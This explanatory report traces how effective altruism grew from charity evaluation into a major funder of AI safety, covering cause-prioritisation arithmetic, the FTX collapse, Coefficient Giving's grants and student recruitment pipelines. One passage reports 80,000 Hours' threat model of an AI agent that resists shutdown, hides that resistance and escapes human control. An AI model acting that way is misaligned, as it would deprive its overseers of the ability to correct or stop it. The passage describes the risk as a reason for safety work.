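# How effective altruism grew, and whether its institutions shaped its members' views of AI

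## What effective altruism is and how AI entered it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. It began with the question of which charities save or improve the most lives per dollar. It has since become a main source of money, staff and ideas for work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and many of its members now rank those dangers above global poverty.

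The standard definition of effective altruism comes from William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher and one of the movement's founders. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) describes an intellectual project, working out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and a practical one, acting on the answers. The definition does not require people to give away a particular share of their income, and it does not specify a cause. It treats everyone's wellbeing as counting equally, but only as a working assumption. It also does not limit evidence to randomised trials. MacAskill considers the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries a proper question for the movement, even though no trial could measure it.

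The movement became known for much more concrete work. GiveWell (2026), a charity evaluator, has directed more than $1 billion to malaria prevention over nineteen years, mostly for bed nets and preventive medicine given to young children in the malaria season. It estimates that this money will save more than 235,000 lives.

### The founders and an older circle

GiveWell grew out of a group of eight friends in the finance industry who wanted to know where to donate. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, the friends asked private foundations to share what they had learned, but the foundations refused. In 2007 two of the group, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and began doing the research full time. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, GiveWell met the donors Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz in 2011, beginning a partnership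 that led to the movement's largest grantmaker.

In Oxford, meanwhile, the philosopher Toby Ord had decided to give much of his income to effective charities. In November 2009, Ord, Bernadette Young and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can for people willing to pledge at least a tenth of their income. Within a year, 64 people had joined and pledged $21 million, according to Giving What We Can's *Our history*. In February 2011, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd traces the idea to a chart Ord showed him that ranked health treatments by how much illness each one prevents per dollar.

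The two Oxford groups needed a parent legal entity to pay staff, and in December 2011 seventeen people voted on its name. MacAskill's *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* (2014) reproduces the shortlist, which included "Rational Altruist Community" and "Effective Utilitarian Community". "Centre for Effective Altruism" won clearly. MacAskill had intended the Centre to have no public presence and thought the idea too abstract to catch on.

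Concern about AI is older than the name "effective altruism". Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, and it came to specialise in the danger of machines more intelligent than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity as a whole. The rationalist community, whose members share an interest in reasoning and in AI, formed around Yudkowsky's essays and later the website LessWrong.

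These people and the charity evaluators belonged to circles that shared members, readers and a city before the movement had a name. Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Jeff Kaufman's *A Name for a Movement?* quotes a 2007 blog post in which Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruist" and urged readers to think with the numbers and not just with their feelings about an oil-soaked bird. The charity movement therefore did not discover AI late, and some of the people who joined it probably brought their worry about AI with them.

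### Comparing whole problems

GiveWell compared charities. The step that opened the way to AI was cause prioritisation, which means comparing whole problems, such as malaria and AI risk, to decide which deserves the next dollar or career. The usual method scores each problem on its scale, its neglectedness and its tractability (80,000 Hours says "solvability"). 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits the method to Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and puts it in quantitative form:

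good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three brackets stand for scale, tractability and neglectedness, and multiplying them cancels the middle terms. Cancer is larger in scale than malaria, since it causes 8% of the world's ill health against malaria's 2.7%. Ageing is larger still, but many scientists think it is very hard to slow, so it scores lower on tractability. Neglectedness depends on how much extra money raises a field's spending in percentage terms. An extra $1 million raises spending on a $100 million field by 1%, and on a $300 billion field by about 0.0003%. 80,000 Hours used those two spending figures for factory farming and global health respectively, and calculated that factory farming was more than 1,000 times as neglected.

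Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa, which in the 2000s could have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Large funders have since funded most of those opportunities, and the cheapest programmes that still need money cost around $3,000 per life saved.

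80,000 Hours lists several weaknesses in the method. A narrow problem tends to score higher than a broad one, so an analyst can change a cause's rank by defining it more narrowly or broadly. Scoring scale also requires an exchange rate between different kinds of benefit. In the published table, cutting the risk of extinction by 1% earns the same score as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain, and says that in practice it judges scale by what matters most to future generations. A reader who rejects that exchange rate but accepts the rest of the method can reach a different ranking. Using its own assumptions, 80,000 Hours concluded in 2016 that AI risk was over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations*.

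### From poverty to AI, one step at a time

80,000 Hours' current guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, retraces how the organisation arrived at its ranking, starting with poverty in rich countries. Someone on the US poverty line has about 20 times the income of the world's poorest 800 million people, so a dollar should go roughly 20 times as far when given to them. Choosing the best health programmes might multiply that by five, giving the hundredfold advantage on which the early movement built its appeal. Some of the original data behind the comparison of health programmes contained errors that exaggerated the top result, but the best programmes stayed well ahead after correction.

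If distance does not make suffering matter less, perhaps species does not either. One campaign against caged eggs cost about $85 million over ten years and, according to 80,000 Hours, has spared around a billion hens from cages.

The guide then applies the same reasoning to time. Suppose someone leaves broken glass in a forest and a child cuts a foot on it. The injury is just as bad if it happens in a hundred years. This reasoning leads to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The strength of the argument depends on how many people may live in the future. If humanity lasted another 100 million years with one generation per century, there would be a million more generations.

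The effects of most attempts to help people in the distant future would fade long before those people were born. Preventing extinction would have a lasting effect, so longtermists concentrate on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The guide compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if only the present generation counts, but incomparably worse if everyone who might have lived later counts too. On this basis, 80,000 Hours ranks climate change below engineered pandemics. It expects warming to do enormous damage but finds nothing in the UN climate panel's reports to suggest that it would end civilisation.

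AI comes last in the sequence. AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and AI safety is the research and policy work meant to reduce it. 80,000 Hours worries most about people losing control of AI systems. In its scenario, a company trains an AI agent to pursue a long-term goal, such as making money. Whatever the goal, the agent is more likely to reach it if nobody switches it off and if it has more resources, so training may produce a system that resists shutdown and hides its resistance. One such system would be a nuisance, but if systems more capable than people ran most of the economy, the loss of control could be irreversible. 80,000 Hours first wrote about AI in these terms in 2013, put global catastrophes third on its list of problems in 2014, and by 2016 thought AI was the most likely cause of the next great historical transition.

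### The calculation and its inputs

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, set the two ends of this path side by side. They work with expected value, which multiplies the worth of each outcome by its probability. For the near term they take malaria nets, at about $4,000 per life saved, so that $100 saves 0.025 of a life on average. (GiveWell's current average is nearer $5,000, according to Giving What We Can's *We should’ve done it in 1955*, which changes little.)

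Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of carefully aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would therefore lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. A donation of $100 is a ten-millionth of $1 billion, so it lowers the risk by one in a trillion. The value of that reduction depends on how many lives are at stake. Greaves and MacAskill give three estimates of the number of future lives, and the top row of the table adds a case that counts only people alive today.

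| Lives at stake | Lives saved per $100 spent on AI | Compared with nets (0.025) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive today) | 0.008 | Nets do three times as much good |
| 100 trillion (the "restricted" estimate) | 100 | AI does 4,000 times as much |
| 10<sup>18</sup> (the "low" estimate) | 1 million | AI does 40 million times as much |
| 10<sup>24</sup> (the "main" estimate) | 1 trillion | AI does 40 trillion times as much |

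With these inputs, the case for AI rests entirely on future people, but with a higher estimate of the risk it doesn't have to. Greaves and MacAskill chose 0.1% to be cautious, and they cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median answer was 5%. With 5% in the top row, $100 saves 0.4 of a life, sixteen times as much as nets, counting only people alive today. If the other inputs stay fixed, AI and nets break even at a risk of about 0.3%. This is why someone can doubt longtermism and still put AI first. 80,000 Hours gives Neel Nanda, who now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one example.

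The weakest input is how much risk a dollar removes. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and the 1% is their own estimate. Even at a 5% risk, if $1 billion prevented only 0.01% of catastrophes, bed nets would again save more lives, about six times as many, counting only people alive today. The calculation also assumes the money does no harm, such as speeding up the technology it is meant to make safe.

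80,000 Hours' guide equates a 1% cut in the chance of a disaster that could kill everyone with saving about 80 million lives. This is correct only if 1% means one percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9%. Cutting a 10% risk by one hundredth, to 9.9%, would save a tenth as many, or about 8 million.

The size of the future is also open to dispute. Greaves and MacAskill note that the largest scenario anyone takes seriously tends to outweigh all the others. For example, a 0.01% credence that humanity fills the Milky Way adds at least 10<sup>32</sup> expected lives. They acknowledge the worry that tiny credences in speculative scenarios could then determine the whole case, and give the smaller estimates for that reason. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* raises a different objection. People who want to reduce existential risk usually think it is high. But if the risk were, say, 20%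 in every century, humanity could expect only about four more centuries after this one, and surviving the present danger would gain far less than 100 trillion lives. Longtermists can answer that the danger is concentrated in the present and will fall once humanity has learned to handle its new technologies, but the larger figures in the table then depend on this further empirical claim.

The last factor is neglectedness, which Greaves and MacAskill call crucial to their argument. In 2021 they could name only one major foundation with AI as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on AI. 80,000 Hours still estimates that only about 1,000 researchers work on AI alignment and control, but each new funder reduces how much the next dollar can do.

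### Two questions

Anyone can check this arithmetic in a few minutes, but its inputs are judgements about the probability of catastrophe, the effect of a billion dollars and the length of the future. Most people who accept the conclusion have taken at least one of those judgements from somebody else. That is a reason to ask why so many members of the movement came to prioritise AI, and how much the answer should affect whether outsiders trust them.

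There are three accounts of how concern about AI became common in effective altruism. On the persuasion account, members changed their minds because they heard the arguments and saw AI improve. On the institutional account, the movement's funders, courses, jobs and friendships led members towards AI, partly through deference (adopting a belief because trusted people hold it, without checking the reasons). On the selection account, few people changed their minds, and the membership shifted because people already worried about AI joined and stayed while others kept away or left.

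All three explanations can be true of different people, or of one person at different times. Persuasion and institutional influence both require the same people to rank AI higher than they used to, whereas selection can raise the movement's average ranking of AI without anyone changing their view. Persuasion and influence are harder to tell apart from each other, since a course that presents good arguments does both.

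None of the accounts can settle whether AI is dangerous, because a belief picked up from friends can still be true. The history matters to outsiders who cannot assess the arguments directly and are tempted to rely on how many people accept them. Agreement among a thousand people would be strong evidence if each had weighed the arguments separately, but it would add little to what a handful of researchers had said if the thousand had relied on those researchers or had joined because they already agreed.

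## Who pays for the movement's work

The institutional account is partly about funding, because whoever pays for salaries, courses and research strongly influences what work members can do for a living. Most of the philanthropic money for AI safety has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist.

### A partnership becomes a grantmaker

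Moskovitz and Tuna started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 and intend to give away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. GiveWell worked with the couple, at first under the name GiveWell Labs, on a project to look into any cause, including ones where nobody can run a trial. The project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). The two organisations now have separate staff, money and governing bodies.

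Open Philanthropy still depended on the couple after it became independent of GiveWell. For most of its history it operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", as Coefficient Giving said when explaining its new name.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began funding AI safety in 2015. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalls in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that very few philanthropists then thought seriously about the subject and that the field was short of talent. The early money therefore went mainly to training and new research centres. In 2019, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students near Stanford ran as a side project. The programme, which had five fellows in its first cohort, is now called MATS and trains around 100 people at a time for AI safety research.

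### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the movement gained a second very large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. As a student, Bankman-Fried had met MacAskill, who encouraged him to earn a high salary and give it away. That February, his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with AI and engineered pandemics among its top priorities. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion.

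By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and by September the total was about $160 million. Its staff chose 25 of the first 262, worth $73 million. Another 69, worth $26 million, came from an open call for applications. More than 100 outsiders, each given a budget by the fund, chose the remaining 168, worth $31 million.

The fund collapsed in November 2022. On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX itself had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX could not pay them because it had let Alameda use billions of dollars of customers' money. On 10 November the Future Fund's team and MacAskill, its adviser, resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy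 the next day. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Some grantees had hired people or left jobs expecting money that never came. Others had received their money but now had to worry that the bankruptcy estate would demand it back. Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it for funding, but it also raised its standard for longtermist grants because the field now had less money.

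The effect on total funding is harder to measure. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, added up the grants of several funders and at first found a steady decline from 2022, but withdrew that conclusion after adding several growing funders that the data had left out. A commenter calculated from the original, incomplete figures that longtermist funding was 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022, and animal welfare funding 23% lower. Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem MCF 2025 memo*, put total funding from the movement's wider circle of funders at about $1.2 billion in 2024, with much of the growth coming from the donor network Founders Pledge and the Navigation Fund.

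The damage to trust was more visible. That winter Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys the movement, asked members about the crisis. About half said it had made them concerned about the movement's central organisations and their leaders, and more than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leadership. Average satisfaction with the community fell only a little, and most respondents still trusted its organisations. These figures probably understate the damage, since people who had already left were less likely to answer. In March 2023 *Time* reported that former colleagues had warned some of the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before the collapse.

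Zach and Oscar, the Centre for Effective Altruism's chief executive and chief of staff, write in *Building sustainable momentum* that participation in the Centre's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025. The timing of the fall fits a loss of trust after FTX's collapse, though other causes may have contributed.

### New donors and smaller funds

After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy was again far larger than any other funder of AI safety. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and turned its programmes into funds that other donors could join. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it had always meant to serve many donors and had stayed separate from Good Ventures for that reason. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $100 million in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. Even so, Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley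 $40 billion philanthropy boom* that most of the $7 billion Coefficient had given away by September 2026 came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

Several smaller funders also pay for work on AI. The figures here come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which warns that many of them are best guesses.

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. It recommended about $34 million across 88 grants in 2025, mostly for reducing existential risk from AI and other sources.
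- Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors. It directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025.
- Manifund runs a website where applicants post proposals and anyone can see who funded them and why. About $6 million passed through it in 2025.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave individuals and new organisations $5–6 million a year until 2024. Its recorded grants fell to $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects. A new Transformative AI Fund has taken its place, with about $0.9 million to start.

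Several of these funders share the same donors. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and paid for $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. Both men also put money into Lightcone Commons, a new pool that expected to grant about $45 million in its first round. Longview received early support from Open Philanthropy. An applicant whom Coefficient turns down can apply to other funders, but some of their money also comes from Moskovitz.

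### How a grant is decided

Coefficient Giving's biggest decision is which causes to fund. It compares them by importance, neglectedness and tractability, the method that 80,000 Hours borrowed. Tuna chairs the board, and Moskovitz, Karnofsky, Berger and one other member sit on it, so the main donors help govern the organisation that advises them.

In theory, a common measure could then divide the budget. Coefficient Giving tries to make an extra dollar do about as much good in one fund as in any other, and moves money when it does not. Staff can attempt this calculation for some causes. A programme against lead poisoning, for example, can measure how much lead is in paint and spices, and eventually in children's blood. But nobody can measure a small fall in the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, so staff set intermediate goals, compare grants by judgement and rank them. The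 split between malaria and AI therefore depends on moral and empirical views that calculation cannot settle. Berger, who spent most of his career there on global health, writes that he was at first sceptical that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed, but they funded it anyway.

Once a cause has a budget, the programme staff look for grantees. Coefficient finds most of them through its own research rather than applications, according to Manifund, though it holds some open calls. The process has become short, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, twelve days after first speaking with its founder, the Fields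 medallist Jacob Tsimerman. Staff also encourage grantees to ask for more money, and look for founders when they think a new organisation should exist.

This gives individual employees a great deal of influence. Manifund counts 43 grantmaking staff on Coefficient's AI teams. A recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, said a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Berger worries about what he calls the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors.

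Regranting lets more people choose grantees. A donor gives a budget to someone outside the foundation, who decides where it goes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has around 40 "speculators" with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants. An unusual project can then get funded if one of them supports it, even if a central committee might have rejected it. At the Future Fund, however, regrantors made nearly two-thirds of the early grants but controlled less than a quarter of the money.

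Regrantors do not always judge grants independently. On Manifund, Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a small safety group in Sydney, and was the only regrantor to fund it. He described the assessment behind the grant as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Such influence is probably common. The head of the Transformative AI Fund also evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons, and the manager of another AI safety fund sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' safety programme, so an applicant may encounter the same few people at several funders.

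The donor also keeps the final say over whether a grant is paid. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, and its funders declined to pay the rest of the grant. Berger raises a more practical doubt about regranting at scale, writing that moving grantmakers from Coefficient's payroll to somebody else's is not necessarily a big gain in efficiency.

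### Global health against AI

Critics have described the movement as an AI lobby, but Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development had for many years received "much more money than AI". Readers can partly check this claim against Coefficient's own totals.

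| Coefficient Giving's grants | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $65 million | Over $150 million by early September |
| Global health and wellbeing | Over $400 million, including farm animals | $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, plus other grants |

(Field-building means spending meant to create a research field, through courses, fellowships, conferences, prizes and salaries.)

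Robinson is right for the years up to 2024. Coefficient committed $168 million to AI in 2024, out of more than $650 million for all causes. In a comment on the memo with Hoeijmakers, Moore put GiveWell's giving that year at $200–230 million, which is more than Coefficient's AI total even without counting Coefficient's other health grants. Over the previous decade, Coefficient had also committed more than $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations.

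The gap between global health and AI funding had mostly closed by 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million for people and farm animals together, so people alone may have received no more than AI did. The comparison across all funders is rougher. GiveWell made $418 million of grants in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Adding Coefficient's $400 million would give about $820 million, but that counts some money twice and includes funding for farm animals. Global health therefore received between $420 million and $820 million. Manifund's list of AI safety funders comes to between $510 million and $570 million, depending on how one counts Coefficient's grants. Global health could have received much more than AI safety in 2025 only if its total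 was near the top of its range.

Funding for both AI and health grew very fast in 2026. Berger warned in a March letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. In August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient had planned to give $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations, but raised that to $1 billion in July. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the increase a one-off surge. Without the increase, Coefficient's AI giving would have been nearly six times its allocation to GiveWell.

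Manifund's estimates for all AI safety funders in 2026 total about $1.85 billion, or $1.6 billion without the OpenAI Foundation, which is not part of the movement. GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion. Coefficient Giving also funds other health work, and it announced faster spending across its whole global health and wellbeing portfolio in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026). Unless those other grants total about $600 million, AI safety funding will overtake global health funding this year.

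Coefficient has begun investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that neither it nor Good Ventures has a financial stake in the companies. It expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The money pays for AI or biosecurity work now and may buy bed nets later, so an analyst could fairly count it under either cause.

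### How much comes from one couple

No funder publishes the share of AI safety philanthropy that comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, but the 2025 figures allow an estimate.

Coefficient says it committed $351 million to AI safety, security and field-building that year. Manifund puts the figure at $409 million, based on the public grant lists, because it includes a second fund that pays for work on global catastrophic risks in general. The other funders on Manifund's list gave about $157 million: Longview $60 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $35 million, the Swiss foundation Macroscopic $30 million, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund $15 million, Schmidt Sciences $10 million, Manifund $6 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $1.2 million. The total is therefore about $508 million using Coefficient's figure, or $566 million using Manifund's.

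Other donors supplied over $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025, so the couple supplied about 80% overall. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2025 that outside donors had given mostly to global health, so the couple's share of the AI money is probably higher. The table uses 80% as a low case and 100% as a high one.

| Coefficient's AI giving | Couple's part | Couple's money | All funders | Couple's share |
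|---|---|---|---|---|
| $351 million | 80% | $281 million | $508 million | 55% |
| $351 million | 100% | $351 million | $508 million | 69% |
| $409 million | 80% | $327 million | $566 million | 58% |
| $409 million | 100% | $409 million | $566 million | 72% |

A reasonable central guess for the share is about two-thirds. The total may count some grants twice, for example where one fund gave through another, and removing the duplicates would raise the share. The total also leaves out private donations and several foundations, and including them would lower the share. Adding $40 million from missing donors would lower the 69% in the table to 64%.

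The larger omission is spending outside philanthropy. AI companies pay their own safety researchers, and governments, including those of Britain and the United States, run institutes that test AI models. The couple's share of all spending on AI safety must therefore be lower than two-thirds, perhaps much lower. Their share of philanthropic funding still matters to anyone who wants to study or criticise AI companies without working for one.

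The couple's share may fall in 2026 even though their giving has grown. If Manifund's expectations hold, Coefficient's $1 billion and Moskovitz's $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund would make up about 56% of the total. Most of the fall would come from the $250 million that Manifund tentatively expects the OpenAI Foundation to give. The foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by 1 November, and without its money the couple's share would be about 64%. Donations from Anthropic's newly wealthy shareholders could change the share again.

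A funder as large as Coefficient can affect what members work on without changing anyone's mind, because it chooses which projects' salaries to fund. Coefficient also pays for much of the movement itself. According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026), it is the largest single funder of "meta" charities, which promote effective giving and careers instead of treating patients or doing research. Its budget for such work has risen from about $10 million a year to about $30 million in 2026.

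## How the movement recruits, trains and places people

Donors can pay for jobs in AI safety, but effective altruism relies mostly on student groups, conferences, career advisers and training courses to interest people in them. Together these form a route from a first meeting at university to a job at a nonprofit or an AI company, though few people go through every stage.

Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* collects the histories of several people who took this route. Catherine found 80,000 Hours through an internet search before university, then joined the effective altruism group at Oxford and became interested in AI safety by arguing with friends there who cared about it. Catherine applied for a summer research fellowship that a group member had suggested, went on to a second one in AI governance, and applied to Open Philanthropy on graduating. Gabe received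 a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, as a new student at Harvard. A weekly dining-hall discussion led to a long workshop, a technical course, an internship and a job at OpenAI.

Coefficient Giving, where Bergal makes grants, helps pay for almost every stage. Bergal's team funds recruitment and training, now mostly for AI, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. Its biggest grantees include the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, MATS and BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety.

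The table gives the latest numbers for each stage before a job. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) gives the Centre's figures, and 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives those for AI courses and research fellowships. One person can appear in several rows.

| Stage | Main payers | Place of AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student group's introductory event | Centre for Effective Altruism, Coefficient | One cause among several | About 2,100 in 2025 |
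| Introductory course | Same | One topic among several | About 935 finished through groups in 2025; another 769 finished the Centre's online courses |
| Conference | Centre for Effective Altruism | Talks and private meetings | 3,238 at regional EAGx events and 2,943 at EA Global in 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours' advice | Coefficient | Main subject since 2025 | Four advisers in late 2025 |
| AI safety course (BlueDot) | Coefficient | Whole course | Over 7,000 since 2021 |
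| Paid fellowship | Coefficient and other donors; AI companies for their own | Supervised work | About 2,000 researchers and 300 others expected in 2026 |

### Student groups and conferences

The Centre supports student groups with grants and mentors. The groups' main programme is the introductory fellowship, a discussion course that lasts five to eight weeks. Students read about how to compare charities and then about particular causes, usually including farm animals, engineered pandemics and AI. The last session tends to be about careers.

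Mentors then encourage committed students to apply to conferences, sometimes by having a group fill in the applications together. EAGx events are regional and easier to get into than EA Global, which is aimed at people who are already taking significant steps, such as changing career. AI has been prominent at EA Global from the start. In 2015, one of the main events at the conference in Mountain View, California, was a panel on existential risk from AI.

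Some people encounter these ideas while still at school. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a report from the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), describes the Atlas Fellowship, a summer camp that Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund paid for. In 2022 it chose 100 teenagers from over 4,000 applicants and offered them scholarships of up to $50,000. Evan Osgood, now a Penn student, heard AI safety researchers speak there and came away convinced the problem was serious. Samuel Ratnam went to Atlas and then to Non-Trivial, another programme funded by Coefficient, where he felt the worksheets "indoctrinate you into an ideology". He later returned to teach at Non-Trivial. Both students now do AI safety research.

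### The revived group at Penn

When Hazem Hassan, an engineering student from Egypt, arrived at Penn, its effective altruism group had been inactive since spring 2024. Hassan had discovered the movement in high school. He joined the group's Slack channel but found nobody there. The previous organisers had graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety", according to 34th Street Magazine. Student groups supply that field with recruits, and at Penn this helped leave the group without organisers.

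In *Help revive EA at UPenn*, Hassan listed two organisers, two advisers and about ten interested members, and said the group was starting to seek outside support, for example from the Centre. One reader replied that student groups were a "force multiplier".

Hassan talked about charity at the first general meeting. He told the students that training a guide dog for one blind American cost about $40,000 in 2013, while surgery for trachoma, an eye disease, cost less than $20. The money for one dog would pay for 2,000 operations.

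While rebuilding the group, Hassan read the movement's online forums closely, and his own concerns shifted to AI. What he learned frightened him. A study by the Penn psychologist Philip Tetlock affected him most. In it, even sceptical forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 7.6%. Hassan describes this as a one-in-13 chance that AI kills half of everybody. But the forecast also covered a future in which average happiness falls below four out of ten, a little above Yemen's score today, so the chance of mass death alone must be lower. He had planned to become an entrepreneur and give away his income, but began to consider a career in AI safety instead.

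By August 2026 Hassan and another student were restarting Penn's separate AI safety group, as they announced in *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!* (2026). They had joined the Pathfinder Fellowship, which trains and funds the organisers of such groups. They said an initiative that helps start AI safety groups had pushed them to begin, and Hassan thanked everyone at effective altruism conferences who had told him to do it. They also listed the effective altruism group as a community to recruit from.

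Each of the three accounts explains part of Hassan's story. He was already looking for effective altruism when he went to university, a forecast changed his sense of the danger, and people at the movement's conferences urged him to organise. He revived a defunct club, so he is also more committed than most members. Crystal Lin helped run the group at the University of Toronto. The Centre gave the group money and put her in touch with mentors, whom she found "proselytize-y". She thought the ideas interesting but quit because, she said, "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt".

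### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours offers articles, a podcast, a job board and individual advice. It has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also researched careers in many other causes. In April 2025 it announced that it would focus its new work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people in most intellectual work.

80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three main reasons for the shift: AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, few people are working on its risks, and there is limited time to influence it before laws and norms settle. Until January 2026 the page referred to AGI "by 2030". 80,000 Hours now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance.

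80,000 Hours now does little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. It keeps its old articles online but may promote them less, and it lists jobs unrelated to AI only if they meet a higher standard. It also puts less work into building the effective altruism community. Its advisers had already been giving priority to people interested in AI, so the articles and podcast needed to change more than the advising did. The organisation refers people with other interests to groups such as Animal Advocacy Careers, and says that not everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

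Some members objected to the change. *80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* complains that it came without public consultation. Another critic argued that comparing causes was the core of effective altruism and that 80,000 Hours was "effectively saying the analysis is done". Arden Koehler, who works there, replied that every organisation has to choose an intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is a fair answer for one organisation, but 80,000 Hours (2025) also describes itself as a top entry point into the community, and a newcomer who arrives that way is now more likely to read about AI first.

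### AI safety courses and research fellowships

BlueDot Impact has a staff of seven. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 of the people who have taken its courses now work full time on AI safety. 80,000 Hours suggests that if a course made each of them only 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot would deserve credit for about 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure.

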